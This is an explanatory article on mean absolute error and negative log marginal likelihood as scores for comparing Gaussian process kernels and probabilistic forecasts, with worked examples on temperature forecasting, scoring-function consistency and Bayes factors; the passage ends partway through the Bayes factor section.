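# Mean absolute error and negative log marginal likelihood as criteria for judging probabilistic forecasts and kernel models

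## Forecasts, predictive distributions and Gaussian process models

Mean absolute error (MAE) and negative log marginal likelihood (NLML) are two scores for comparing models that predict numbers, and lower is better for both. MAE is the average distance between a model's predictions and the observed values, in the units of the quantity being predicted. NLML is minus the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigns to its training data as a whole. Both scores often appear in work on Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

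The difficulty comes when they disagree. Suppose an analyst fits two Gaussian process models to 120 days of temperature records. The models differ only in their kernel, the function that sets how strongly the values on any two days go together. The analyst then publishes this table (the figures are invented, but realistic in size):

| | MAE (°C) | NLML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel A | 1.42 ± 0.08 | 251.3 ± 4.1 |
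| Kernel B | 1.51 ± 0.09 | 243.6 ± 3.8 |

The number after each ± is a standard deviation over repeated runs. Each run repeats training and evaluation with a new random seed, a new split of the data or both. Kernel A has the lower MAE and kernel B has the lower NLML, so a reader who wants to forecast temperatures has to choose between them.

Researchers often use only one kind of score. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), on a software replica of a research reactor, compared three kernels and chose the one with the lowest root mean square error as its default. This measure is similar to MAE but squares the errors before averaging. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026) also compared three kernels, but ranked them by minimised negative log likelihood. In *Applications of Gaussian Processes at Extreme Lengthscales*,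 Griffiths (2023) reported both kinds of score for five kernels, averaged over 1,000 simulated astronomical light curves.

### Point forecasts and predictive distributions

A point forecast is a single number, such as a high of 18 °C for tomorrow. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every range of temperatures. For example, a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on 18 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C implies about a 95% chance that the high will fall between 14 and 22 °C and about a 16% chance that it will exceed 20 °C.

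A third forecaster also centres the curve on 18 °C, but with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Although the point forecast is the same, the chance of a high below 13 °C rises from 0.6% to 16%, which matters a lot to someone planning an outdoor wedding.

A predictive distribution is easy to reduce to a point forecast. For a Gaussian, the natural choice is the mean, which is also the median. Recovering the distribution from a point forecast requires more information, because a forecast of 18, for example, is consistent with any spread.

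### What a kernel sets

Gaussian process regression predicts a continuous quantity $y$ from an input $x$, giving a predictive distribution for $y$ at every input. In the temperature example, $x$ is the day and $y$ is that day's high, measured as a departure from the seasonal average.

Gaussian process models start from the assumption that inputs close together are likely to have similar outputs, and the kernel defines what counts as close (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*). Rasmussen and Williams define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables of which every finite selection is jointly Gaussian. With one variable per day, the values on any finite set of days follow a many-dimensional bell curve, specified by a mean for each day and a covariance for each pair of days. Modellers commonly set the mean to zero after subtracting an average,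 so nearly all of the modelling goes into the kernel $k(x,x')$, which supplies the covariances. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, says that the choice of kernel determines almost everything about how such a model generalises, and gives this as the reason two well-known software packages deliberately have no default kernel.

The kernel that most introductions begin with is the squared exponential:

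$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

It has two adjustable numbers, and a model of noisy data adds one more. Statisticians call these numbers hyperparameters.

The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far one must move along $x$ before the function changes much. For a squared exponential kernel in one dimension, the function crosses its mean level upwards an average of $1/(2\pi\ell)$ times per unit of $x$. A length-scale of two days gives one upward crossing about every twelve and a half days, and halving the length-scale doubles the number of crossings.

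The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function varies from its mean. Gramacy shows this in *Gaussian Process Regression* by drawing random functions from a kernel before using any data. The curves stay mostly between −2 and 2 when the signal variance is 1, and range over about −10 to 10 when it is 25.

The noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ represents scatter that the smooth function does not explain, such as thermometer error. It adds to the variance of each observation but does not change the covariance between different observations.

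Changing one of the three hyperparameters changes the best-fitting values of the others. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and refitted the other two hyperparameters. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, and the curve bent sharply to pass through two neighbouring points that differed only by noise. With a length-scale of 3, it rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the real variation as noise around a slowly varying curve.

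### The prediction at a new input

Given training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with observed outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the prediction at a new input $x_*$ follows from a standard rule for joint Gaussians: fix the values already seen and work out the distribution of the one not yet seen. The result is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\bar f_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

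$$\mathbb{V}[f_*] = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

Here $f_*$ is the value of the underlying function at the new input $x_*$, with predictive mean $\bar f_*$ and predictive variance $\mathbb{V}[f_*]$. The vector $\mathbf{y}$ lists the $n$ observed outputs. $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances between training inputs, with entries $K_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j)$. The column vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ lists the covariances between $x_*$ and each training input, and $\top$ transposes it into a row. $I$ is the identity matrix, so $\sigma_n^2 I$ adds the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$. The term $k(x_*,x_*)$ is the variance at $x_*$ before any data are observed. The predictive variance for a new noisy observation at $x_*$ is $\mathbb{V}[f_*] + \sigma_n^2$.

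With a single training point, the matrices are single numbers. Suppose today's high was 19 °C, which is 4 °C above a seasonal average of 15 °C, and set $\sigma_f^2 = 9$, $\sigma_n^2 = 1$ and $\ell = 2$ days. The covariance between today and tomorrow is $9\,e^{-1/8} \approx 7.94$. The predictive mean is $7.94/10 \times 4 \approx 3.2$, so the point forecast for tomorrow is 18.2 °C. The variance is $9 - 7.94^2/10 \approx 2.7$ without noise and 3.7 with it, so the standard deviation with noise is 1.9 °C. This is close to the second forecaster's bell curve above.

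Six days ahead, the covariance with today has dropped to 0.1, so the forecast returns to the seasonal average of 15 °C with a standard deviation of 3.2 °C, about what it would be without today's reading. Shortening the length-scale to half a day has a similar effect on tomorrow's forecast, which becomes 15.5 °C with a standard deviation of 3.1 °C.

Today's reading of 4 °C above average affects the mean of the forecast but not its variance. If today had been 12 °C above average, the model would have forecast a much warmer tomorrow with the same variance. For fixed hyperparameters, the width of the error bars depends only on the input locations. The outputs affect it only when the modeller estimates the hyperparameters from them.

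The formulas also imply that multiplying $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ by the same factor leaves every predictive mean unchanged and multiplies every predictive variance by that factor. Gramacy gives a noise-free example with eight points from a sine wave of amplitude 5 and a model with its signal variance fixed at 1. The predictive mean followed the true curve almost perfectly, but the error bars were far too narrow, and the curve fell outside them at the edges. Estimating the signal variance from the data widened the bars and did not change the mean.

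### Three common kernels

Everything so far has used the squared exponential. Two alternatives turn up just as regularly in comparison tables. Writing $r$ for the distance between two inputs and leaving out the signal variance, the three are:

- Squared exponential, $\exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$: the function is infinitely differentiable, so it has no kinks or corners at any scale.
- Matérn, which for its popular setting $\nu = 3/2$ is $(1+\sqrt{3}\,r/\ell)\exp(-\sqrt{3}\,r/\ell)$: the function has an adjustable degree of roughness, controlled by $\nu$, with one derivative at $\nu = 3/2$, two at $\nu = 5/2$ and none at $\nu = 1/2$.
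- Rational quadratic, $(1+r^2/2\alpha\ell^2)^{-\alpha}$: the function is smooth but varies on many length-scales at once, with a smaller $\alpha$ giving a wider mixture of them.

The Matérn kernel approaches the squared exponential as $\nu \to \infty$, and the rational quadratic kernel does so as $\alpha \to \infty$. Rasmussen and Williams think it is probably very hard to distinguish between values of $\nu \geq 7/2$ using finite, noisy data. They call the squared exponential probably the most widely used kernel in their field, but cite the statistician Michael Stein's objection that it is unrealistically smooth for many physical processes.

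The kernels differ most clearly at a distance. Two values three length-scales apart have a correlation of 0.01 under the squared exponential, 0.03 under the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$, and 0.18 under the rational quadratic with $\alpha = 1$. An observation from last week can therefore still affect a rational quadratic forecast when it has little effect on the other two.

### Training data, test data and cross-validation

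Error on the training data, the input-output pairs a model learns from, is a poor guide to forecasting skill, because a Gaussian process with a short enough length-scale and little noise can pass almost exactly through every pair. Analysts therefore hold back some pairs as test data and measure the error there. For a robot-arm problem with 48,933 pairs, Rasmussen and Williams trained on 44,484 and tested on the remaining 4,449.

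If the analyst also uses held-back data to make choices, such as which kernel to keep, those data become part of the fitting, and the chosen model's error on them will tend to be lower than its error on new data. Analysts usually avoid this by making such choices on a separate portion, the validation data. In *Scalable Deep Basis Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025), tuning is based on validation performance, and the final figures come from an untouched test set.

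When a dataset is small, a three-way split leaves few points in each part. In $K$-fold cross-validation (this $K$ is a count, unrelated to the covariance matrix), the analyst divides the data into $K$ equal parts, trains on all but one, scores the predictions on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many parts as there are data points. Most models must then be refitted $n$ times, but for a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters, a single inversion of $K+\sigma_n^2 I$ gives all $n$ left-out predictions.

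A fair test of a time series model, such as a temperature forecaster, uses test days that come after the training days. If a left-out day sits between two training days, the model only has to fill a gap, which is easier than forecasting.

### How modellers set the hyperparameters

Few people set length-scales by hand. The typical procedure, described in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026), is to choose the hyperparameters that minimise the NLML on the training data. An optimiser starts from a guess, computes the NLML and its slope with respect to each hyperparameter, takes a step downhill, and repeats until the NLML stops improving. The slopes have an exact formula, which saves a lot of computation. In one of Gramacy's examples, with two hyperparameters, the optimiser evaluated the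 likelihood 10 times when it had the exact slopes and 65 times when it had to approximate them.

Leave-one-out prediction is another way to choose hyperparameters. Sundararajan and Keerthi (1999), in *Predictive Approaches for Choosing Hyperparameters in Gaussian Processes*, proposed choosing those that make each left-out observation as probable as possible given the others. Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, warns that leave-one-out with squared error ignores the predictive variances and, because of the rescaling property above, cannot determine the overall scale of the kernel. In the experience of Johnson and colleagues, NLML training tended to be faster and to generalise better than the leave-one-out version based on probabilities.

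The NLML can have several local minima, so an optimiser that starts in the wrong place can settle in a worse one. Williams points out that separate optima correspond to different interpretations of the same data, for instance a quickly varying function with little noise or a slowly varying one with a lot. Johnson and colleagues recommend searching over the logarithms of the hyperparameters, which gives the optimiser steeper gradients. *The Random Forest Kernel and other kernels for big data* (2014) restarted the search from 20 random points for each kernel.

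The analyst who made the opening table would do this search once per kernel in every run. They would report the lowest NLML that the optimiser reached on the training data, and compute the MAE from the fitted model's point forecasts for the test days. A poor search can therefore make a kernel's reported NLML higher than the lowest value the kernel could reach.

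## What mean absolute error measures

For $N$ test days with forecasts $\hat y_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the MAE is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat y_i - y_i|$$

MAE takes the absolute value of each error before averaging, so a forecast that is 2 °C too warm and another that is 2 °C too cold have an MAE of 2 °C. Their bias, the average of the signed errors, is 0. The forecasting textbook chapter *Error measures* gives an example in which demand for a product alternates between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 is unbiased and has an MAE of 1. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is always too low, but its MAE is only 0.5.

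### Why the median minimises absolute error

Suppose that tomorrow's rainfall will be 0, 0, 1, 2 or 12 mm, with a one-in-five chance for each entry in the list. The median is 1 mm and the mean is 3 mm. The expected errors of these two forecasts are:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mm (median) | 2.8 | 24.8 |
| 3 mm (mean) | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Raising the forecast from 1 mm to 1.1 mm shows why the median has the lower absolute error. The forecast moves 0.1 mm further from three of the outcomes (0, 0 and 1) and 0.1 mm closer to the other two, so the average distance goes up. It makes no difference that one of those two is 12 mm, because only the number of outcomes on each side matters. The best forecast therefore has equal probability on both sides.

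Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives the general argument for continuous outcomes. Let $G(a)$ be the probability that the outcome is at most $a$. Raising the forecast $a$ slightly increases the error for the outcomes below it and reduces the error for those above it, so the slope of the expected absolute error is

$$G(a) - [1 - G(a)] = 2G(a) - 1$$

The slope is zero when $G(a) = 1/2$, that is, when $a$ is the median. It is negative below the median and positive above it, so the minimum is at the median. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + (a-\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the outcome. It is smallest at $a = \mu$, where it equals $\sigma^2$.

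The median can be a poor forecast for planning. If a shop sells a spare part on fewer than half of all days, the median of daily sales is zero, so a forecast of zero every day has the lowest expected MAE. A shop that used this forecast to order stock would never order the part, even though some customers want it.

### Consistent scoring functions

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, puts this matching of scores to forecasts in general terms. A scoring function $S(a,y)$ gives the penalty for forecasting $a$ when the outcome is $y$. A functional $T$ is a rule that extracts a number from a distribution, such as its mean or its median. The scoring function is consistent for the functional if, for every distribution $F$ in the class under study and every alternative forecast $a$,

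$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(T(F),Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_F[S(a,Y)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over outcomes $Y$ that follow $F$. For a forecaster who believes $F$, no forecast has a better expected score than $T(F)$. The function is strictly consistent if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Absolute error is consistent for the median and squared error for the mean.

Other functions are also consistent for the median. Gneiting shows that, under mild conditions, they all have the form $|g(a)-g(y)|$, up to a constant factor, where $g$ is a function that never decreases. For example, $g$ can be the logarithm, so the median is still the best forecast when the analyst measures absolute errors on a log scale.

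### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting showed what can go wrong when the score and the forecast do not match. He simulated a volatile daily asset value $Y_t$:

$$Y_t = Z_t^2, \qquad Z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_t^2), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 0.05 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.20\,Y_{t-1}$$

Each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and on the size of the previous day's value, so volatile days come in clusters. The asset value averages 1 in the long run. It is the square of a Gaussian variable, so it is strongly skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones.

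Three forecasters each issue 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. The statistician knows how the data arise, including the actual value of $\sigma_t^2$, and forecasts the true mean, which is $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. These are their average scores:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | $\sigma_t^2$ | 0.97 | 5.07 |
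| Optimist | 5 | 4.35 | 22.73 |
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 0.96 | 7.61 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing and never changes the forecast, has the lowest absolute error. The statistician wins clearly on squared error.

On a day when $\sigma_t^2 = 1$, the asset value is the square of a standard Gaussian variable. The statistician forecasts its mean, 1, which is too high about 68% of the time. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.455, where it is 0.86, and it rises as the forecast moves away in either direction. It happens to be about the same for the statistician's forecast (0.97) as for the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 (0.96). Under squared error, the pessimist's large misses on the rare high-value days count for much more.

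Gneiting then added a forecaster who knows what the statistician knows and issues whichever number is best for the score in use. For absolute error this is the true median, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, and the forecaster's average error was 0.86, well below everyone else's.

Someone whose losses grow in proportion to the miss would have lost slightly less with the pessimist's number than with the statistician's, so I would not call this a defect in absolute error. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the pessimist is the better forecaster. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the scoring function in advance, or asking them for a specific functional and scoring it with a function that is consistent for that functional.

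A constant forecast of 0.05 is an extreme case. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) give a less artificial example in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, where they simulated the failure times of 10,000 products. Two of their forecasters know everything about each product's failure time except a last random wait, which follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one month. One forecaster uses this distribution, while the other uses an exponential distribution with a mean of half a month.

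For a forecast of $a$ months, the expected absolute error here is $a - 1 + 2e^{-a}$. If both forecasters report their means, the one with the wrong distribution has the lower error, 0.71 against 0.74. If they report their medians, the one with the right distribution does better, with 0.69 against 0.76. A misspecified model can therefore have a lower MAE than the true one just because its errors move its mean closer to the true median.

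### Gaussian predictions and transformed targets

An ordinary Gaussian process avoids this problem because each of its predictive distributions has the same mean and median. That single value is therefore the appropriate point forecast for both MAE and root mean squared error (RMSE).

The same problem arises when the analyst transforms the target. Quantities that are always positive and span a wide range, such as river flows, are often easier to model on a log scale. Suppose a Gaussian process fitted to $\log y$ gives a prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. On the original scale, the median is $e^{\mu}$ and the mean is $e^{\mu + s^2/2}$. The median is simply the exponential of $\mu$ because the exponential function preserves order, so half of the probability still lies below the transformed value. The mean is higher than the median because the exponential stretches high values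 more than low ones.

The size of the gap depends on $s$. For a prediction with a median of 100, in any units, the formulas for this distribution give:

| Standard deviation on log scale | Mean | Expected absolute error of median | Expected absolute error of mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 113 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| 1.0 | 165 | 113 | 126 |

When the predictions are precise, the choice between the mean and the median hardly matters. At a standard deviation of 1, using the mean raises the expected absolute error by 12%, which is larger than the gap between the two kernels in the opening table. The mean also depends on the error bars, so if two kernels have identical medians but one is less certain, the less certain kernel will have higher mean forecasts and a different MAE.

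A warped Gaussian process learns the transformation from the data. Snelson, Rasmussen and Ghahramani introduced the method in *Warped Gaussian Processes*, where they advise predicting the median for absolute error and the mean for squared error. The median is again easy to find by reversing the transformation on the Gaussian's mean, but the mean requires a numerical integral. For the strength of steel under prolonged stress, with 1,266 test cases, they reported an average absolute error of 16.4 megapascals for a plain Gaussian process, 15.6 for one fitted to logs and 15.0 for the warped version. Squared error gave the same order, at 654, 587 and 554.

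Some researchers score the mean with both MAE and RMSE. *Compositionally-Warped Gaussian Processes* (Rios and Tobar, 2019) does this when comparing fourteen models, including on the task of predicting the age of abalone, a sea snail. Averaged over 65 runs, the plain Gaussian process had the lowest RMSE, 2.158 years, but eleven of the thirteen warped models had a lower MAE than the plain model, whose MAE was 1.543 years. One of those eleven had an MAE of 1.525 and an RMSE of 3.980, nearly twice that of the plain model.

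The mismatch between mean and absolute error cannot explain that high RMSE, because the mean is the forecast that minimizes expected squared error. I suspect a few test cases had very large errors. A warped model's mean depends on the far tail of its distribution, which the training data barely constrain. The mismatch may have raised the warped models' MAE, though, so their advantage on that measure could be larger than published.

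How much this matters in general is debatable. Lindgren notes that scoring the predictive mean by absolute error is common, and thinks it is unlikely to be a major problem because the mean and median are often close. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, call the practice incoherent, but the effect is small in their own example. For a moderately skewed distribution, they found an expected absolute error of 0.195 for the mean and 0.192 for the median.

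A forecast's mean and median usually take little computation, so there is little reason not to use the one that suits each metric. *From Samples to Scenarios* (2025) does this, computing squared error on the mean forecast and absolute error on the median. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026), a study of electricity prices, uses the median for both MAE and RMSE, while acknowledging that RMSE goes naturally with the mean, so its RMSE figures may be somewhat too high.

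### MAE against root mean squared error

Even when the mean and median coincide, MAE and RMSE can rank two models differently, because they weigh the same misses differently. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it is also in the units of the outcome. Suppose two models make these errors on four test days:

| Errors (°C) | MAE | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
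| 0, 0, 0, 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The model that is perfect on three days and far out on the fourth has the lower MAE but a much higher RMSE. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on ocean forecasts, gives the exact relation:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(|\varepsilon|)$$

where $\text{Var}(|\varepsilon|)$ is the variance of the absolute errors. In the first row all the errors are the same size, so the variance is zero and the two scores agree. In the second row the variance is 2.43, and $0.81 + 2.43 = 3.24$, which is $1.8^2$. RMSE is never lower than MAE, and the gap between them shows how uneven the misses are.

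For Gaussian errors centred on zero, RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE, but real errors are often more uneven. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an MAE of 0.3308 and an RMSE of 0.5085 for a model of California house prices, a ratio of 1.54. For a dataset of electricity consumption with sharp spikes, the MAE was 0.0216 and the RMSE was 0.0401, a ratio of 1.86.

The argument over whether RMSE or MAE is better is more than two centuries old. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, says that neither is inherently better and that the choice should depend on the distribution of the errors. The model with the lowest RMSE makes the data most probable if the errors are independent and Gaussian with the same variance, while the model with the lowest MAE does so if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier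 tails. According to Hodson, the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error is optimal for Gaussian errors, but allowed the astronomer Arthur Eddington to add a footnote saying that absolute error often works better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

This resistance to a few large misses is useful when they come from faulty readings. If a broken thermometer records 40 °C on one winter day, every model will have a huge error on that day, and an RMSE comparison could be decided by which model happened to forecast slightly higher. With MAE, that day's error counts only in proportion to its size. But when the user most wants to avoid large misses, as a fruit grower wants to avoid missing a frost, RMSE is more relevant. Large misses can affect likelihood-based scores even more if the model's error bars are narrow.

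### Units and error bars

MAE is convenient mainly because its size is meaningful on its own. Anyone who uses weather forecasts can judge whether the 0.09 °C difference between the two kernels in the opening table matters. Hodson points out that a likelihood is informative only in comparison with the likelihood of another model. But the same MAE can be good for one quantity and bad for another. *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent if average demand is about 2,000 and poor if it is about 30.

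MAE does not depend on a model's predicted uncertainty. The two forecasters who both predicted 18 °C for tomorrow, one with a standard deviation of 2 °C and the other with 5 °C, will have the same absolute error whatever the temperature turns out to be. Similarly, because of the rescaling property of Gaussian processes, multiplying kernel A's signal and noise variances by 100 would make its error bars ten times as wide but leave its MAE at 1.42 °C.

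*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) lists six practical uses of forecasts, all of which involve judging risks, computing probabilities or constructing intervals, and concludes that MAE and similar measures cannot evaluate forecasts for any of them. The continuous ranked probability score, which generalises absolute error to full predictive distributions, is one alternative.

An analyst who has only the MAE can still roughly check the error bars. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, the MAE is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so kernel A's 1.42 °C corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 °C. The model is overconfident if its stated standard deviations are mostly around 1 °C, and its error bars are much too wide if they are mostly around 5 °C.

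## What the negative log marginal likelihood measures

The NLML measures the probability density a model assigns to the training data, so unlike MAE, it depends on the model's error bars as well as its point forecasts.

The word "marginal" refers to an average. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over the functions its kernel allows. For any one function, the noise model gives the density of the observed data. The marginal likelihood averages that density over all the functions, weighted by their probability before any data are observed. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes the result as the probability of the observed data "calculated before any data became available".

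### The formula and its three terms

For a Gaussian process with zero mean, the average has an exact formula. Writing $K_y = K + \sigma_n^2 I$ for the covariance matrix of the noisy observations,

$$\text{NLML} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{y}^\top K_y^{-1}\mathbf{y} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K_y| + \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term measures data fit. The quadratic form $\mathbf{y}^\top K_y^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ is a squared distance between the data and the model's mean of zero. If all the observations were independent with variance 1, it would be the sum of their squares. Correlations change the distance so that patterns the kernel makes likely count as closer to the mean than unlikely ones.

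The second term contains the determinant $|K_y|$, which depends on the inputs and hyperparameters but not on the outputs. The term grows with the volume of the region over which the model spreads its probability. The total probability is always 1, so a model that covers a large region has a low density there. Textbooks usually call this term the complexity penalty, though it is negative when the model concentrates its probability in a small region.

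The third term is a constant of about 0.92 per observation, or 110.3 for the 120 days of temperatures in the opening table. It cancels when two models are compared on the same data, and some authors leave it out. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*, minimise a loss without the constant and without the factors of one half. These omissions change the minimum value of the loss but not the best hyperparameters, so two programs can print different values for the same fitted model.

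The NLML can be negative, because a probability density can be greater than 1.

### Two observations by hand

Suppose the training data are two days' temperatures, measured in °C from the seasonal average. Each has a total variance of 1, signal and noise together, and the correlation between them is 0.8:

$$K_y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |K_y| = 1 - 0.64 = 0.36, \qquad \mathbf{y}^\top K_y^{-1}\mathbf{y} = \frac{y_1^2 + y_2^2 - 1.6\,y_1 y_2}{0.36}$$

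If both days are 1 °C above average, the quadratic form is $0.4/0.36 \approx 1.11$. If one day is 1 °C above and the other 1 °C below, it is $3.6/0.36 = 10$. The three terms then add up as follows, with a model that treats the days as independent for comparison:

| Data | Correlation | Data fit | Log-determinant | Constant | NLML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.556 | −0.511 | 1.838 | 1.883 |
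| (1, −1) | 0.8 | 5.000 | −0.511 | 1.838 | 6.327 |
| (1, 1) or (1, −1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.838 | 2.838 |

The independent model gives both datasets the same score. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 lowers the NLML by 0.96 if the days agree and raises it by 3.49 if they are opposite.

The best correlation is usually somewhere in between. If the data are (1, 0.6), raising the correlation makes the log-determinant fall and the data-fit term rise:

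| Correlation | Data fit | Log-determinant | NLML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 2.52 |
| 0.92 | 0.83 | −0.94 | 1.73 |
| 0.99 | 4.32 | −1.96 | 4.20 |

For a squared exponential kernel without noise and readings one day apart, a correlation of 0.92 means a length-scale of about 2.4 days, and 0.99 means about 7 days. With the longer length-scale, the two readings should be almost identical, so a difference of 0.4 °C is very improbable. The lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* describe the same trade-off for larger datasets, where a longer length-scale tends to worsen the data fit and reduce the complexity penalty.

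The NLML uses the density that the model gave the training points before seeing them. This differs from how closely the fitted curve follows those points, because the curve is computed after the model has seen them. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, fits one dataset with three length-scales and points out that shortening the length-scale gives an almost exact fit without improving the marginal likelihood.

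### One prediction at a time

The probability of two events together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule repeatedly to the training data, and taking logarithms, gives

$$-\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each term scores a prediction of one observation from those before it. For a Gaussian process, that prediction is a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $s_i^2$ (including noise), so

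$$\text{NLML} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2 s_i^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log s_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi \right]$$

In the two-day example with data (1, 1), the model has no earlier reading to use on the first day, so it predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score is $0.5 + 0 + 0.92 = 1.42$. Given the first reading of 1, it predicts a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36 for the second day. The error is 0.2, and the score is $0.06 - 0.51 + 0.92 = 0.46$ after rounding. The total is $1.42 + 0.46 = 1.88$, as before. With data (1, −1), the error on the second day is 1.8 and the score is 4.91, so the total is 6.33.

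The quadratic form is therefore the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by its predicted variance. The determinant is the product of the predicted variances ($1 \times 0.36$). If the analyst keeps the days in order and fixes the hyperparameters beforehand, the NLML for 120 days of temperatures is the total score of 120 successive forecasts, each based on all the previous days.

The negative log marginal likelihood does not depend on the order in which we predict the days. With a correlation of 0.8 and data (1, 0.6), predicting the days in order gives $1.42 + 0.46$, and predicting them in reverse gives $1.10 + 0.78$. Both add up to 1.88. The total absolute error does depend on the order, and is 1.20 °C in the first case and 1.12 °C in the second. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that, within a broad family of scores for Bayesian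 predictions, only the log score always gives the same total in every order.

### Leaving out every possible subset

Fong and Holmes also connect the marginal likelihood to cross-validation. In leave-$p$-out cross-validation, the analyst holds out $p$ of the $n$ observations, predicts each of them from the other $n-p$, and repeats this for every possible choice of the $p$ observations. Let $S(p)$ be the average log predictive density per held-out observation. Their result is

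$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S(p)$$

For the data (1, 0.6), holding out one day at a time gives negative log densities of 0.46 and 0.78, which average 0.62. Holding out both days leaves no training data and gives 1.42 and 1.10, which average 1.26. The two averages again sum to 1.88.

With 120 observations there are about $10^{36}$ possible held-out sets, and a single matrix calculation covers them all. *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores* (Porta Mana, 2019) derives an equivalent result by averaging leave-one-out scores over every subset of the data.

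If the analyst fixes the hyperparameters in advance, the NLML scores the model's prediction of each observation before the model uses that observation, so it is not a training error in the usual sense. A model can bring its MAE on the training data close to zero by memorising the data, but it cannot lower its NLML that way.

A drawback is that the sum gives equal weight to predictions from almost all of the data and predictions from almost none. Fong and Holmes note that 10% of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. For 120 days, 12 of the 120 terms use between 0 and 11 days of training data, but someone forecasting tomorrow's temperature has all 120. The term closest to that situation is $S(1)$, the leave-one-out score. The terms with little training data also depend heavily on the prior (what the model assumed before seeing data), so some variants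 of the marginal likelihood drop them.

Researchers disagree about whether the whole sum is better than $S(1)$ alone. Porta Mana prefers the whole sum, because a hypothesis should account for small collections of data as well as large ones. Williams says that the marginal likelihood gives the probability of the data under the model's assumptions, while leave-one-out estimates predictive performance whether or not those assumptions hold. Leave-one-out should therefore, he argues, be more robust when the model is wrong. Williams's argument seems stronger for forecasting, because a forecaster with 120 days of data does not benefit from how well a model would have done with only five.

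The same decomposition gives a score for new data. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, compute a held-out log score by subtracting the log marginal likelihood of the training data from that of all the data. In the two-day example with data (1, 1), the negative log marginal likelihood is 1.88 for both days together and 1.42 for the first day, so the log score for the second day is −1.88 − (−1.42) = −0.46.

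### Differences between models as Bayes factors

The NLML is a logarithm, so a difference between two models corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. The Bayes factor for model B against model A is

$$\frac{p(\mathbf{y}\mid B)}{p(\mathbf{y}\mid A)} = e^{\text{NLML}_A - \text{NLML}_B}$$

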